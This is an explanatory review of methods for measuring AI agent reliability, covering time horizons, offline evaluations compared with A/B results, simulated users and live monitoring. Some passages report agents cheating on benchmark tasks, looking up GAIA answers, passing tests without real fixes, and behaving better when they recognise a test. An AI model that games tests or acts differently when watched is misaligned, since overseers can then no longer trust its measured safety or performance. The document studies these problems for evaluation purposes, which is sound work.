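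The graceful degradation score is more useful. It divides each task into three to six weighted subtasks and adds up the weights of those the agent completes. In one software task, finding the cause of a slow database query is worth 0.25, fixing it 0.35, preserving the data 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that completes only the first two subtasks scores 0.60, but would score zero on a pass-or-fail measure. The score measures how much work the agent finished, but not whether it failed safely. A refund agent that pays the customer and then fails to record the payment would get partial credit, although the shop might have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

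Average scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest group to 0.44 for the longest, but scores on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. This is probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. If each call succeeded 97% of the time, an agent would complete 83% of six-call tasks and 54% of twenty-call tasks.

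The paper also concludes that success falls faster than r^H predicts, because one mistake leads to others. As evidence, it gives the results of two models, treating medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. But with the same assumed lengths, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than r^H predicts from their short-task scores. On average, the models succeeded on 50.5% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 46%. Since each group contains different tasks, the comparison can't show whether errors compound.

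Its measure of "meltdown", or incoherent behaviour, could also flag an agent that is working normally. It flags an agent whose last five tool calls are sufficiently varied, and the published threshold requires at least four different tools. An agent could meet that condition by searching, opening a page, reading a file and writing a report. DeepSeek V3, one of the best models, triggered the measure in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks.

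### Adding steps to the same kind of task

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) uses synthetic tasks whose length can change without changing the type of work. In three of the four tasks, a model tracks account balances, follows a changing variable or edits a short text over up to 32 operations. In the fourth, an agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool that reveals one link at a time. The study covers nine models and 10,664 trajectories. The models are old or small by the standards of late 2026 and include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

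To separate the number of steps from the length of the text, Mittal ran the first three tasks under different context conditions:

- In the natural condition, the model receives one instruction per turn and keeps the whole conversation.
- In the compressed condition, it receives the same instructions over the same number of turns, but keeps only a running state and the recent messages.
- In the padded condition, it receives all the instructions in a single message.

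Doubling the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% in the natural condition, 33% in the padded condition and 50% in the compressed one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

The result is a good reason not to delete an agent's history just to save money, but it is weaker evidence that long contexts are harmless. Shortening the history may have removed intermediate results that the model needed, and in the other two conditions the text grew along with the number of steps. Zhao separated text length from the number of steps more cleanly by asking for 24 arithmetic results each time and lengthening only the lists of numbers in the prompt. This added 144 tokens and lowered the share of correct runs by 11.5 percentage points. Asking for 48 results instead of 24, with the long lists in place, changed the share by only 1.3 points,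 which could be chance. On a second model, both changes mattered. These tasks involved no tools, so how much each factor matters for agents is still unknown.

Mittal also reports that r^H fitted better than two other shapes in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But it fits the tool-calling task poorly. Seven of the nine models succeeded in every run at two steps, and none succeeded in more than 33% at sixteen. If r were constant, the success rate at sixteen steps would be the square of the rate at eight. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at eight steps, so its rate at sixteen should have been about 76%, but it was 13%. Judging by the percentages, each result seems to come from only about 15 runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Formatting errors may contribute to it. Across the study, 21% of trajectories contained output that the scaffold could not read as a valid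 action, and this became more common as tasks grew longer.

Measuring the hazard requires counting first mistakes among runs that are still correct. Mittal instead infers a rising hazard from a fall in accuracy per step, from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third. If an early mistake makes every later balance wrong, accuracy falls during the task even when the hazard is constant, so the fall doesn't show that the hazard rises.

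The study's best-known figures are projections for benchmarks and production work, based on an average r of 0.61. Applying r^H to that average can't produce them, since 0.61^8 is about 0.02 and the projection for eight steps is 0.42. Averaging success rates over tasks with different values of r could explain the gap. Suppose 27% of the combinations of model and task have r = 0.999, 28% have r = 0.93 and 45% have r = 0.18. Their average r is 0.61, and the table shows their average success rate.

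| Steps | 0.61^H | Average over the invented mixture | Mittal's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.0006 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30 | below 0.000001 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Many other mixtures would fit as well. If the projections come from a mixture like this, they don't describe any individual agent. At 100 steps, agents in the first group of the mixture would succeed 90% of the time, and the rest would almost never succeed. A company that wants to know how its own agent will do has to measure r on its own tasks, at several lengths.

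### METR's time horizons

METR has tracked the length of tasks that agents can complete across several generations of models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable measurement.
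2. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

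*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, though both doubled about every seven months. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). A constant hazard would have given an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

Mixed difficulty probably explains much of the difference. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. It can reach 80% success only on tasks so short that there are few it always fails. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull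 curve as under METR's type of curve, and the data can't show which curve is right.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* interprets the same data differently, treating the time a human needs for a task as a rating of its difficulty, much as a chess rating describes an opponent's strength. The practical advice depends on which interpretation is right, because checking the work at intervals should help a great deal if mistakes accumulate, but less if the agent fails because one part of the task is too hard for it.

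Figures for the newest models are high but uncertain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used for much of 2026 take a person 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. It was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

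METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is slower on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

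The growth trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how human times were treated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Systematic errors in those times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

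### Leaving an agent to work unattended

The 50% horizon is far too long for a company deciding how long to leave an agent unsupervised. The 80% horizon is closer to what the company needs, but at that length the agent still fails one task in five. Both horizons also come from tidy, self-contained tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times longer.

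Splitting a long task into short ones doesn't help by itself. *Beyond pass@1* claims that splitting would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short ones. But every part has to succeed, and if eight parts each succeed independently 92.9% of the time, all eight succeed only 55% of the time.

The gain comes from checking each part before going on. The agent with r = 0.99 has a 0.7% chance of finishing all 500 steps. If the steps are divided into 50 blocks of ten, a program checks each block perfectly, and the agent can retry a failed block once, that chance rises to 63%. With two retries per block, it rises to 96%. Zhao saw a similar effect: when a model was given the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. Like retrying a whole task, retrying blocks suits writing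 code better than issuing refunds.

Continuous work also differs from a single long task. A refund agent that settles 200 requests a day for a month does 6,000 short tasks, and r^H applies to each separately as long as nothing carries over. If the agent keeps notes between requests, one mistaken note can affect hundreds of later refunds. The experiments here can't measure that effect because their tasks are separate. In *Beyond pass@1*, every run starts with a fresh copy of the files and ends within 70 steps. Even within a single task, giving agents a notepad never improved their scores on the longer tasks and made six of the ten models perform worse.

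The prepared tasks also keep the same instructions and tools throughout, so they can't show what happens when these change over several weeks and an agent still relies on notes it made before the changes.

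## Studies that compare offline scores with results in use

Suppose a new version of the refund agent scores two points higher than the old one on the shop's prepared requests. The shop wants to know whether more customers will get their refunds settled correctly. Repeating runs, adding faults or lengthening tasks can't show this, because none of these experiments measure live use. A few studies, mostly from companies that run A/B tests on their own products, report both offline scores and results from live use.

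### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its grades with people's. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify (Schultzberg, October 2026), argues that this check doesn't tell a team which changes it can release without an A/B test. To decide that, a team needs to know whether shifts in the offline score predicted shifts in the online outcome across many past changes of the same kind. Schultzberg calls this predictive relationship trial-level surrogacy. The term comes from medicine, where a blood measurement may correlate with survival across patients, yet a drug that improves the measurement may not help anyone live longer.

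The same can happen with the refund agent. Suppose the judge is good at recognising clear explanations, and a new prompt makes every explanation clearer. The score rises, and people agree with the judge's grades. But if most refunds fail because the lookup tool leaves out the delivery date, the agent settles no more refunds than before. Schultzberg proves that a score can account for the whole effect of each change on individual users and still not predict which changes will help. A score can also predict which changes will help without accounting for their whole effect on individual users.

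A team therefore needs a log of the offline effect and A/B result of each past change. One change isn't enough, because its result may not hold for others.

### When to ship, test or drop a change

Schultzberg's rule uses such a log to estimate the risk of a wrong decision. The team ships a change without an A/B test if the chance that it brings no online benefit is 10% or less, drops it if the chance that it does bring a benefit is 10% or less, and otherwise runs an A/B test. A team can choose a stricter limit than 10%.

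The paper's example is a customer-support agent with 200 past changes. The offline measure is the share of replies that resolve the request correctly. The online measure is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a handover to staff or another contact within seven days. The true effects of the changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points offline and 0.3 points online. The true offline effects account for 60% of the variation in the true online effects (a squared correlation of 0.6).

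The team sees only estimates of these effects, with a standard error of 1 point offline and 0.3 points online. True differences between changes make up 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, of the variance in the offline estimates, and 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5, of the variance in the online ones. The squared correlation in the log is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. A team that used this figure uncorrected would think its offline tests are much less useful than they are. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known noise from both variances before calculating the correlation.

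For a measured offline gain of x points, the predicted online gain in this example is 0.05 + 0.093 · (x − 0.5) points, and true effects vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.22. At x = 2.94, the prediction is 0.28 points, which leaves a 10% chance that the change doesn't help. The team therefore ships the 14% of changes that score above +2.94 points, drops the 6% that score below −3.02, and runs A/B tests on the remaining 80% or so. If these numbers applied to the refund agent, its two-point gain would also need an A/B test, because it would have a 19% chance of not helping customers.

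Better offline tests help only to a degree. Halving the noise in the offline estimate lowers the shipping threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points. Raising the squared correlation to 0.9 lowers it to 1.85 points, but 57% of changes would still need an A/B test.

The rule also depends on grouping changes properly. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which one group does better than the other both offline and online, but the offline score doesn't predict the online result within either group. Pooling the groups gives a squared correlation of 0.81 between offline and online results. For example, if model upgrades usually help on both measures and prompt edits rarely help on either, a team can see from a pooled log that upgrades beat edits, but can't use it to choose between two edits.

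Separate groups need more data, and few teams are likely to have enough. In simulations with a 5% limit on wrong releases, rules estimated from 100 past changes exceeded the limit in 20% of cases. With 400 changes, they exceeded it in 6%. Schultzberg's calculation also assumes, for simplicity, that effects follow a normal distribution.

### A judge that treats two versions differently

An LLM judge can make many mistakes and still correctly identify the better of two versions if its error rates are the same for both. In Schultzberg's example, the old version gives good replies to 63% of requests and the new one to 65%. For both versions, the judge passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. The resulting pass rates are 58.55% for the old version and 60.25% for the new one, so the true gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7.

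Now suppose the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The new version's pass rate falls to 58.30%, and the true gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25. Adding test conversations would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, then with a measured loss of 0.25, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

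Bias in an LLM judge is a particular danger when a team changes the underlying model, since judges tend to give their own output higher scores. To detect the bias, people have to grade a sample of replies from both versions. A team that validated its judge only on the old version has no evidence about how it scores the new one. Human grades can also be used to correct a single version's failure rate for judge error, but comparing versions requires human grades for each.

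### Why a team should still test some changes it would ship

Once a team follows the rule, it stops collecting online results for the changes it ships or drops without an A/B test. Suppose its programmers gradually learn to write prompts that produce long, polished replies, which the judge scores highly and customers ignore. Changes with large offline gains would then stop helping customers. The team still runs A/B tests on changes with smaller gains, but those results could look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that no analysis of those results can rule out such a decline.

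The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the shippable changes anyway. The sample needs to be random because the changes that already worry the team may not be typical. These audits can still be slow to reveal a problem. A team that makes 100 changes a year would ship about 14 of them on the offline score alone, and auditing one in five of those would give it about three results a year. Teams can also weaken the rule by revising a change until its score just clears the threshold, because releases then cluster where the risk is highest.

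### A weak result from headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real data, using 183 pairs of headlines from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of A/B tests run by a media website. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online outcome was the share of people who clicked. The corrected squared correlation was 0.023. Noise doesn't explain the low correlation, because it would have reduced the true figure by only about a third. The shipping threshold was 134 on a 100-point scale, so the rule sent every headline to an A/B test.

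That is the right decision for a score that predicts so little, but the result is almost no evidence about agents, because writing headlines involves no tools or conversation. The judge also rated a different quality from the one the A/B tests measured, and a headline that leaves out the point of the story may well get more clicks. The 183 pairs covered ten kinds of wording change, with at most 27 pairs of each, so a stronger relationship could exist for some kinds of change.

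*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used the same archive to study language models as substitutes for human participants. The models' raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect measured in people. Calibrating the answers closed the gap, but calibration requires some human results.

### Paired results from products in use

The digital bank Nubank has published some of the most favourable evidence for offline testing. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) compared eleven versions of an agent that helps customers whose bank cards haven't arrived. LLM judges measured how often each version failed offline, for example by mishandling a replacement card or leaving a case unresolved. To measure satisfaction online, the bank asked customers after a conversation how likely they were to recommend it. Versions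 that failed less often offline had more satisfied customers, and one that barely reduced failures offline also barely raised satisfaction. The two best versions reduced the failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the satisfaction score by 37 points over the baseline.

The share of customers served without staff also rose by 29 points, so the higher satisfaction isn't explained by the bank passing difficult cases to staff, a possibility Gupta and colleagues point out.

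However, the baseline could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff, while later versions could track a delivery and order a new card. Almost any sensible test would detect an improvement that large. The results are weaker evidence that rewording a prompt to get a slightly better score would help customers. The bank also rejected versions with low offline scores before release, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked any of them.

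Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that the size of the online gain is hard to predict.

| Agent | Fall in offline failures | Rise in satisfaction score | Rise in share served without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | About 20 to 25 points | 37 points | 29 points |
| Debt management | 3.5 points | 40 points | 2.9 points |
| Credit limits | 15 and 11 points on two kinds of failure | 4.5 points | 7.5 points |

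Each agent has its own judges, so the offline figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a team that used the card agent's results to predict how much satisfaction would follow from a given offline gain would have been badly wrong about debt management. Offline scores and satisfaction both improved for all three agents, which is useful for deciding what to try next but not for forecasting results.

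Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, provide a larger and stricter test from Meta. They had 489 comparisons from 27 A/B experiments on a conversational assistant that uses tools. The changes ranged from new versions of the model to new system prompts. Their offline test works in three steps:

1. Each version replies to the same 4,832 prepared conversations.
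2. A classifier trained on past conversations estimates how likely the user would be to come back within six hours. The average over all replies is the version's raw score.
3. A formula combines the difference in raw scores with three other facts known in advance, and predicts whether engagement will rise or fall. One of these facts is whether the new model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

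Li and colleagues then held the formula fixed and applied it to later experiments. The main test covered 113 comparisons from eight of those experiments. The raw score predicted 72 effects, of which 24 matched the A/B result, 31 were in the opposite direction, and 17 had no clear effect online. The formula predicted 75 effects, of which 58 matched and none were in the opposite direction.

The large improvement from calibration came almost entirely from comparisons between models of different tiers. The raw score got the direction wrong in 31 of those 35 comparisons, and the formula corrected this by taking the tiers into account. On the 78 comparisons within a tier, the raw score was right in 23 of 40 predictions and the formula in 25 of 42. Both were right more often than wrong, and Li and colleagues could not show that the formula was better there.

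The raw score may have failed across tiers because the classifier learned from one set of models and misjudged the style of another, which would be similar to the bias in Schultzberg's judge. The pooled result is a poor guide to the decisions that teams make most often, such as choosing between two prompts for the same model. The results within a tier are more useful for those decisions, and there about 60% of the predicted effects showed up clearly online.

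An offline test that a company already uses may do even worse. Li and colleagues examined five other evaluation tools in use at Meta, including LLM judges and rule-based checkers, on a separate set of 157 comparisons. One tool got none of its predictions right, and the best matched the A/B result for 45% of the effects it predicted, compared with 73% for the formula.

Li and colleagues also found that a small set of prepared conversations predicts effects better if the conversations are well chosen. They used an LLM judge to find messages that weak and strong assistants would probably answer differently. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of predicted effects that were right with the share of real effects that were found. F1 was 66% with 100 conversations chosen this way, compared with 32% for 100 random ones. The advantage shrank as the sets grew, and the researchers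 describe the analysis as exploratory. Like other deliberately chosen cases, these conversations are suitable for comparing versions but not for estimating how often an agent fails in use.

Offline scores may also help a team choose among ideas. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to product recommendations at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. A language model grades the proposals on several criteria, and the researchers compared its grades with A/B results. The overall grade had a correlation of 0.668 with the online outcome. Among the four individual criteria with reported correlations, correctness had the highest (0.742) and feasibility the lowest (0.488). About 87% of the time, a proposal that helped got a higher overall grade than one that did harm.

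A correlation of 0.668 leaves more than half of the variation in results unexplained, since its square is 0.45. Only proposals that reached an A/B test have online results, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the grades would have sorted the others. It also comes from grading written plans for a recommendation system, not from testing how an agent behaves with customers.

These studies measure satisfaction, engagement and sales in use, so none of them shows that an offline test predicts reliability. Engagement is an especially doubtful measure for a refund agent, because a customer who comes back within six hours may be pleased with the service but more likely hasn't received the refund. To find out whether its offline scores predict reliability, a shop would need to compare them with the number of wrong payments and refusals, which means checking enough real cases to count them.

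### Patches that pass tests but would not be merged

Offline scores can mislead about how good an agent is as well as whether it has improved. SWE-bench Verified gives coding agents real problems from open-source projects and uses the projects' automated tests to decide whether each patch solves its problem. In practice, maintainers also read a patch before merging it into the main code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that roughly half of the AI agents' patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 agent patches and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An agent with 34% of its patches accepted would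 therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores.

Some rejected patches were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. The reasons for rejection varied between models, which the test scores didn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, code quality improved most, which the tests don't measure.

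METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current agents. The evidence that the gap was growing is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the models that led the field at their release.

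METR (2025) reported a similar problem in an earlier study that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 harder tasks. The model passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR considered this an overestimate of its ability because the patches often lacked adequate tests or documentation.

Automated tests can also be too strict. In a discussion of faulty coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that programmers write the tests in a patch to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it checked patches for 27 problems, it found only one problem where the tests had wrongly rejected a patch. In this benchmark, accepting bad patches therefore seems to be the bigger source of error.

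The gap between agents and people looks smaller in actual projects. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) examined patches meant to make programs faster and found that projects merged 57% of agents' patches and 65% of people's. But developers may discard an agent's poor attempts before submitting them, which isn't possible on a benchmark. Half of the merged agent patches were accepted within about two minutes, while the median for human patches was more than two and a half hours. Such a fast merge may mean that a developer had already checked the patch, or that nobody checked it carefully. Merging is therefore a more realistic standard than passing a test, but it doesn't prove that the code works.

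### Simulated customers and real people

The simulated customer is a likely source of error in offline scores for customer-service agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and then 31 language models play the customer in the 165 airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. The same agent, which used GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced a higher success rate than people did.

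The simulated customers were easier to serve than people, who often wrote short messages and left out details that the agent had to ask for. A person might say only that they need help with a return, while a simulator might give a name, email address, order number and date all at once. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of messages from people. An agent that never asks for missing information could do well in such a test and then fail with real customers.

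More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini simple instructions to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more realistic, but the agent's success rates moved further from those it had with real people.

A constant error of 14 points would matter little if the shop only wanted to compare two versions. The study can't show whether the error is constant, because people interacted with only one agent. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also compared simulated and human customers on τ-bench, gives some reason to doubt that it is. According to Caban, it found that simulations made the agent look worse than it was on difficult tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. If a new version improved mainly on one of these groups, simulations could therefore overstate or understate the improvement.

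Agents also succeeded less often with customers who spoke African American Vernacular English than with those who spoke Standard American English, and the simulation was less accurate for the first group. A shop that tests its agent only with simulated customers could miss that the agent serves some real customers badly.

People and τ-bench's automatic check also disagreed about what counted as success. Of the runs that failed the check, participants considered 71% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. This doesn't mean that the check was usually wrong, because a customer may believe an agent that says the refund is done even though the database contains no refund. But the check can fail a valid solution that its designers didn't expect, and it ignores whether the agent explained anything clearly. A shop needs both customers' judgments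 and the automatic check, because each can miss what the other detects.

The participants were playing a role and had no money at stake, so even these results are not from real use. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulations, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same. This is a sensible compromise, particularly for a shop with too little traffic for an A/B test.

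### When a model recognises a test

Offline results can also differ from results in use because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Possible clues include a customer who gives every detail in the first message, an email address ending in example.com, or a shop database with only twelve orders. A model that notices them might follow rules more carefully than usual, or look for a way to get a high score.

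Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 4% of real conversations, but recognises three quarters of test conversations as tests and breaks no rules in those. Its measured rate is 1%. If the next version recognises 90% of the tests, its measured rate falls to 0.4%, even if it behaves the same with customers. The shop would see an improvement that doesn't exist, and adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

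There is evidence from 2026 that this is a practical concern. For example, agents in Rabanser and colleagues' tests looked up GAIA's answers. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less in a replayed test but also mentioned more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may have been better at detecting the test, and we can't tell which from the lower attack rate alone. Counting mentions of the test doesn't settle this either, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

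OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations. In the forecasting study by Williams and colleagues, a new model continued users' past conversations with ChatGPT, so the messages had the typing errors, missing details and changes of subject found in normal use. This removes the clues that come from invented customers.

Using real messages doesn't remove clues in the tools, which matter more for agents. If a simulated refund tool always answers instantly or returns records that contradict each other, a model could still tell that the situation is artificial. Williams and colleagues traced a large forecasting error to their simulated environment. That error may not have involved the model recognising a test, but it shows that real messages alone don't make a test realistic.

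A shop could look for such effects by replaying a random sample of live requests in its test environment, with the same model and scaffold, and comparing the agent's first decisions with those it made for real customers. If the agent breaks rules less often in the replay than it did with customers, by more than chance would explain, the offline failure rate is too low. The cause could be a difference in the tools rather than the agent recognising the test, but either way the shop shouldn't use that rate to decide how closely to supervise the agent.

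## Measuring reliability on live work over time

A shop that released a refund agent in January has to keep grading a sample of its live work to know whether the agent still works as well in June. Prepared tests alone can't show this, and neither can an A/B test that ended in February. The shop also needs a way to tell a real decline from chance variation, a change in its customers or a change in the grading.

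### What to log and what to count

The shop should start by logging whole trajectories. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring service, gives a typical list of contents: the messages to and from the agent, its instructions, its tool definitions, and an identifier that links the steps of a conversation. The service samples recent trajectories, typically every ten minutes, then scores them and plots the scores on a dashboard. The shop should also log which versions of the model, prompt, tools and refund policy were in use, so that it can compare versions later.

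The shop then has to choose what to count. Suppose 100 customers each ask for one refund. The agent settles 90 of these requests in one conversation, but the other ten customers have to come back twice before they get their money. The failure rate is 17% if the shop counts failed conversations (20 of 120), 10% if it counts customers who experienced a failure, and zero if it counts requests that the agent never settled. The request is probably the best unit for this shop, as long as a request counts as failed when the customer has to come back.

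*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for judging whole interactions rather than single answers, but this isn't always possible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about a million tool calls individually because it could not link the separate requests that customers' agents sent to Anthropic's models. Agents that made many calls therefore influenced the results more than agents that made few.

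### Choosing which conversations to grade

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but the estimate is imprecise when failures are rare, as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains. To improve precision, the shop can also grade a larger share of risky conversations, such as those with large payments, several parcels, a tool error or a second contact.

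*CARE*, the system for a customer-service agent in production, treats low satisfaction, long dialogues and repeated requests to speak to a person as reasons to inspect a conversation, but not as proof of failure. It keeps such signals out of the judge's prompt so they can't influence the grade. If the system can't confirm a failure, it records the case as inconclusive or sends it to a person.

Suppose the refund agent handles 6,000 conversations in a month, of which 600 are risky. The shop grades 300 random conversations from the risky group and finds 90 failures. It grades 300 from the other 5,400 and finds six. The failure rate among all 600 graded conversations is 16%, but this overstates the agent's failure rate because half the sample came from the risky tenth of the traffic.

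To correct this, the shop weights each failure by the number of conversations it represents. It graded one in two risky conversations and one in 18 of the others, so each failure counts as 2 in the risky group and 18 in the rest. The estimate is 90 × 2 + 6 × 18 = 288 failures in 6,000 conversations, or 4.8%. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to estimate failure rates from uneven samples.

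In this example, the margin of error for the overall rate is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a simple random sample of 600. The margin for the risky group shrinks more, from about 11 points to 4.

This weighting works only if every conversation has some chance of selection and the shop knows that chance. If it never grades conversations with five-star ratings, it can't estimate how many of them failed. Automatic tools can cause a similar problem. Google Cloud's service lets users limit how many trajectories it grades in each run. If the agent reaches that limit only at busy times, conversations from those times are less likely to be selected, and a plain average will give them too little weight.

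### Biases in the available signals

Some evidence about failures arrives without anyone grading a conversation. Each kind has its own bias.

| Signal | What it can show | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Verified outcome, such as the bank's payment record | Whether the right amount reached the right customer | It arrives late, and doesn't show whether a refusal was justified |
| Repeat contact within seven days | That the first conversation may not have solved the problem | It misses customers who give up, and includes some with a new question |
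| Override by staff | That a person disagreed with the agent | It depends on how carefully staff check, and on which cases they see |
| Escalation to staff | That the agent did not finish the case alone | It includes appropriate handovers, and changes with the handover rule |
| Customer rating | Whether the customer was pleased | Only some customers answer, and an undeserved refund may earn a high rating |

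Verified outcomes are the strongest evidence, but they arrive late, which can make recent work look better than it is. Customers may take weeks to notice a wrong payment, so this week's refunds will have fewer known errors than last month's. The shop should compare refunds at the same age, for example 30 days after the conversation.

Overrides are hard to interpret because people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A company that treated every interruption as a failure could therefore wrongly conclude that its agent was getting worse as its users gained experience. Some interruptions had nothing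 to do with mistakes. In 7% of cases, users stopped the agent because it had helped enough for them to continue alone.

Approvals can also mislead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention. If someone on the shop's staff approves 199 of 200 refunds, the agent may be very good, or the reviewer may not be reading them.

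Automatic text-quality scores cannot replace checking results. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), when models worked from the accumulated dialogue instead of a fresh prompt, measures of coherence and stability rose while accuracy fell. The drop occurred within the first 20 turns, before a monitor would have had a baseline for comparison. An agent that performs badly from the start can also look stable on a chart.

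### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An LLM judge can grade far more conversations than staff can, but the shop has to correct for its errors. The judge's sensitivity is the share of successful conversations that it passes. Its specificity is the share of failed conversations that it fails. The judge's pass rate is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

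Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

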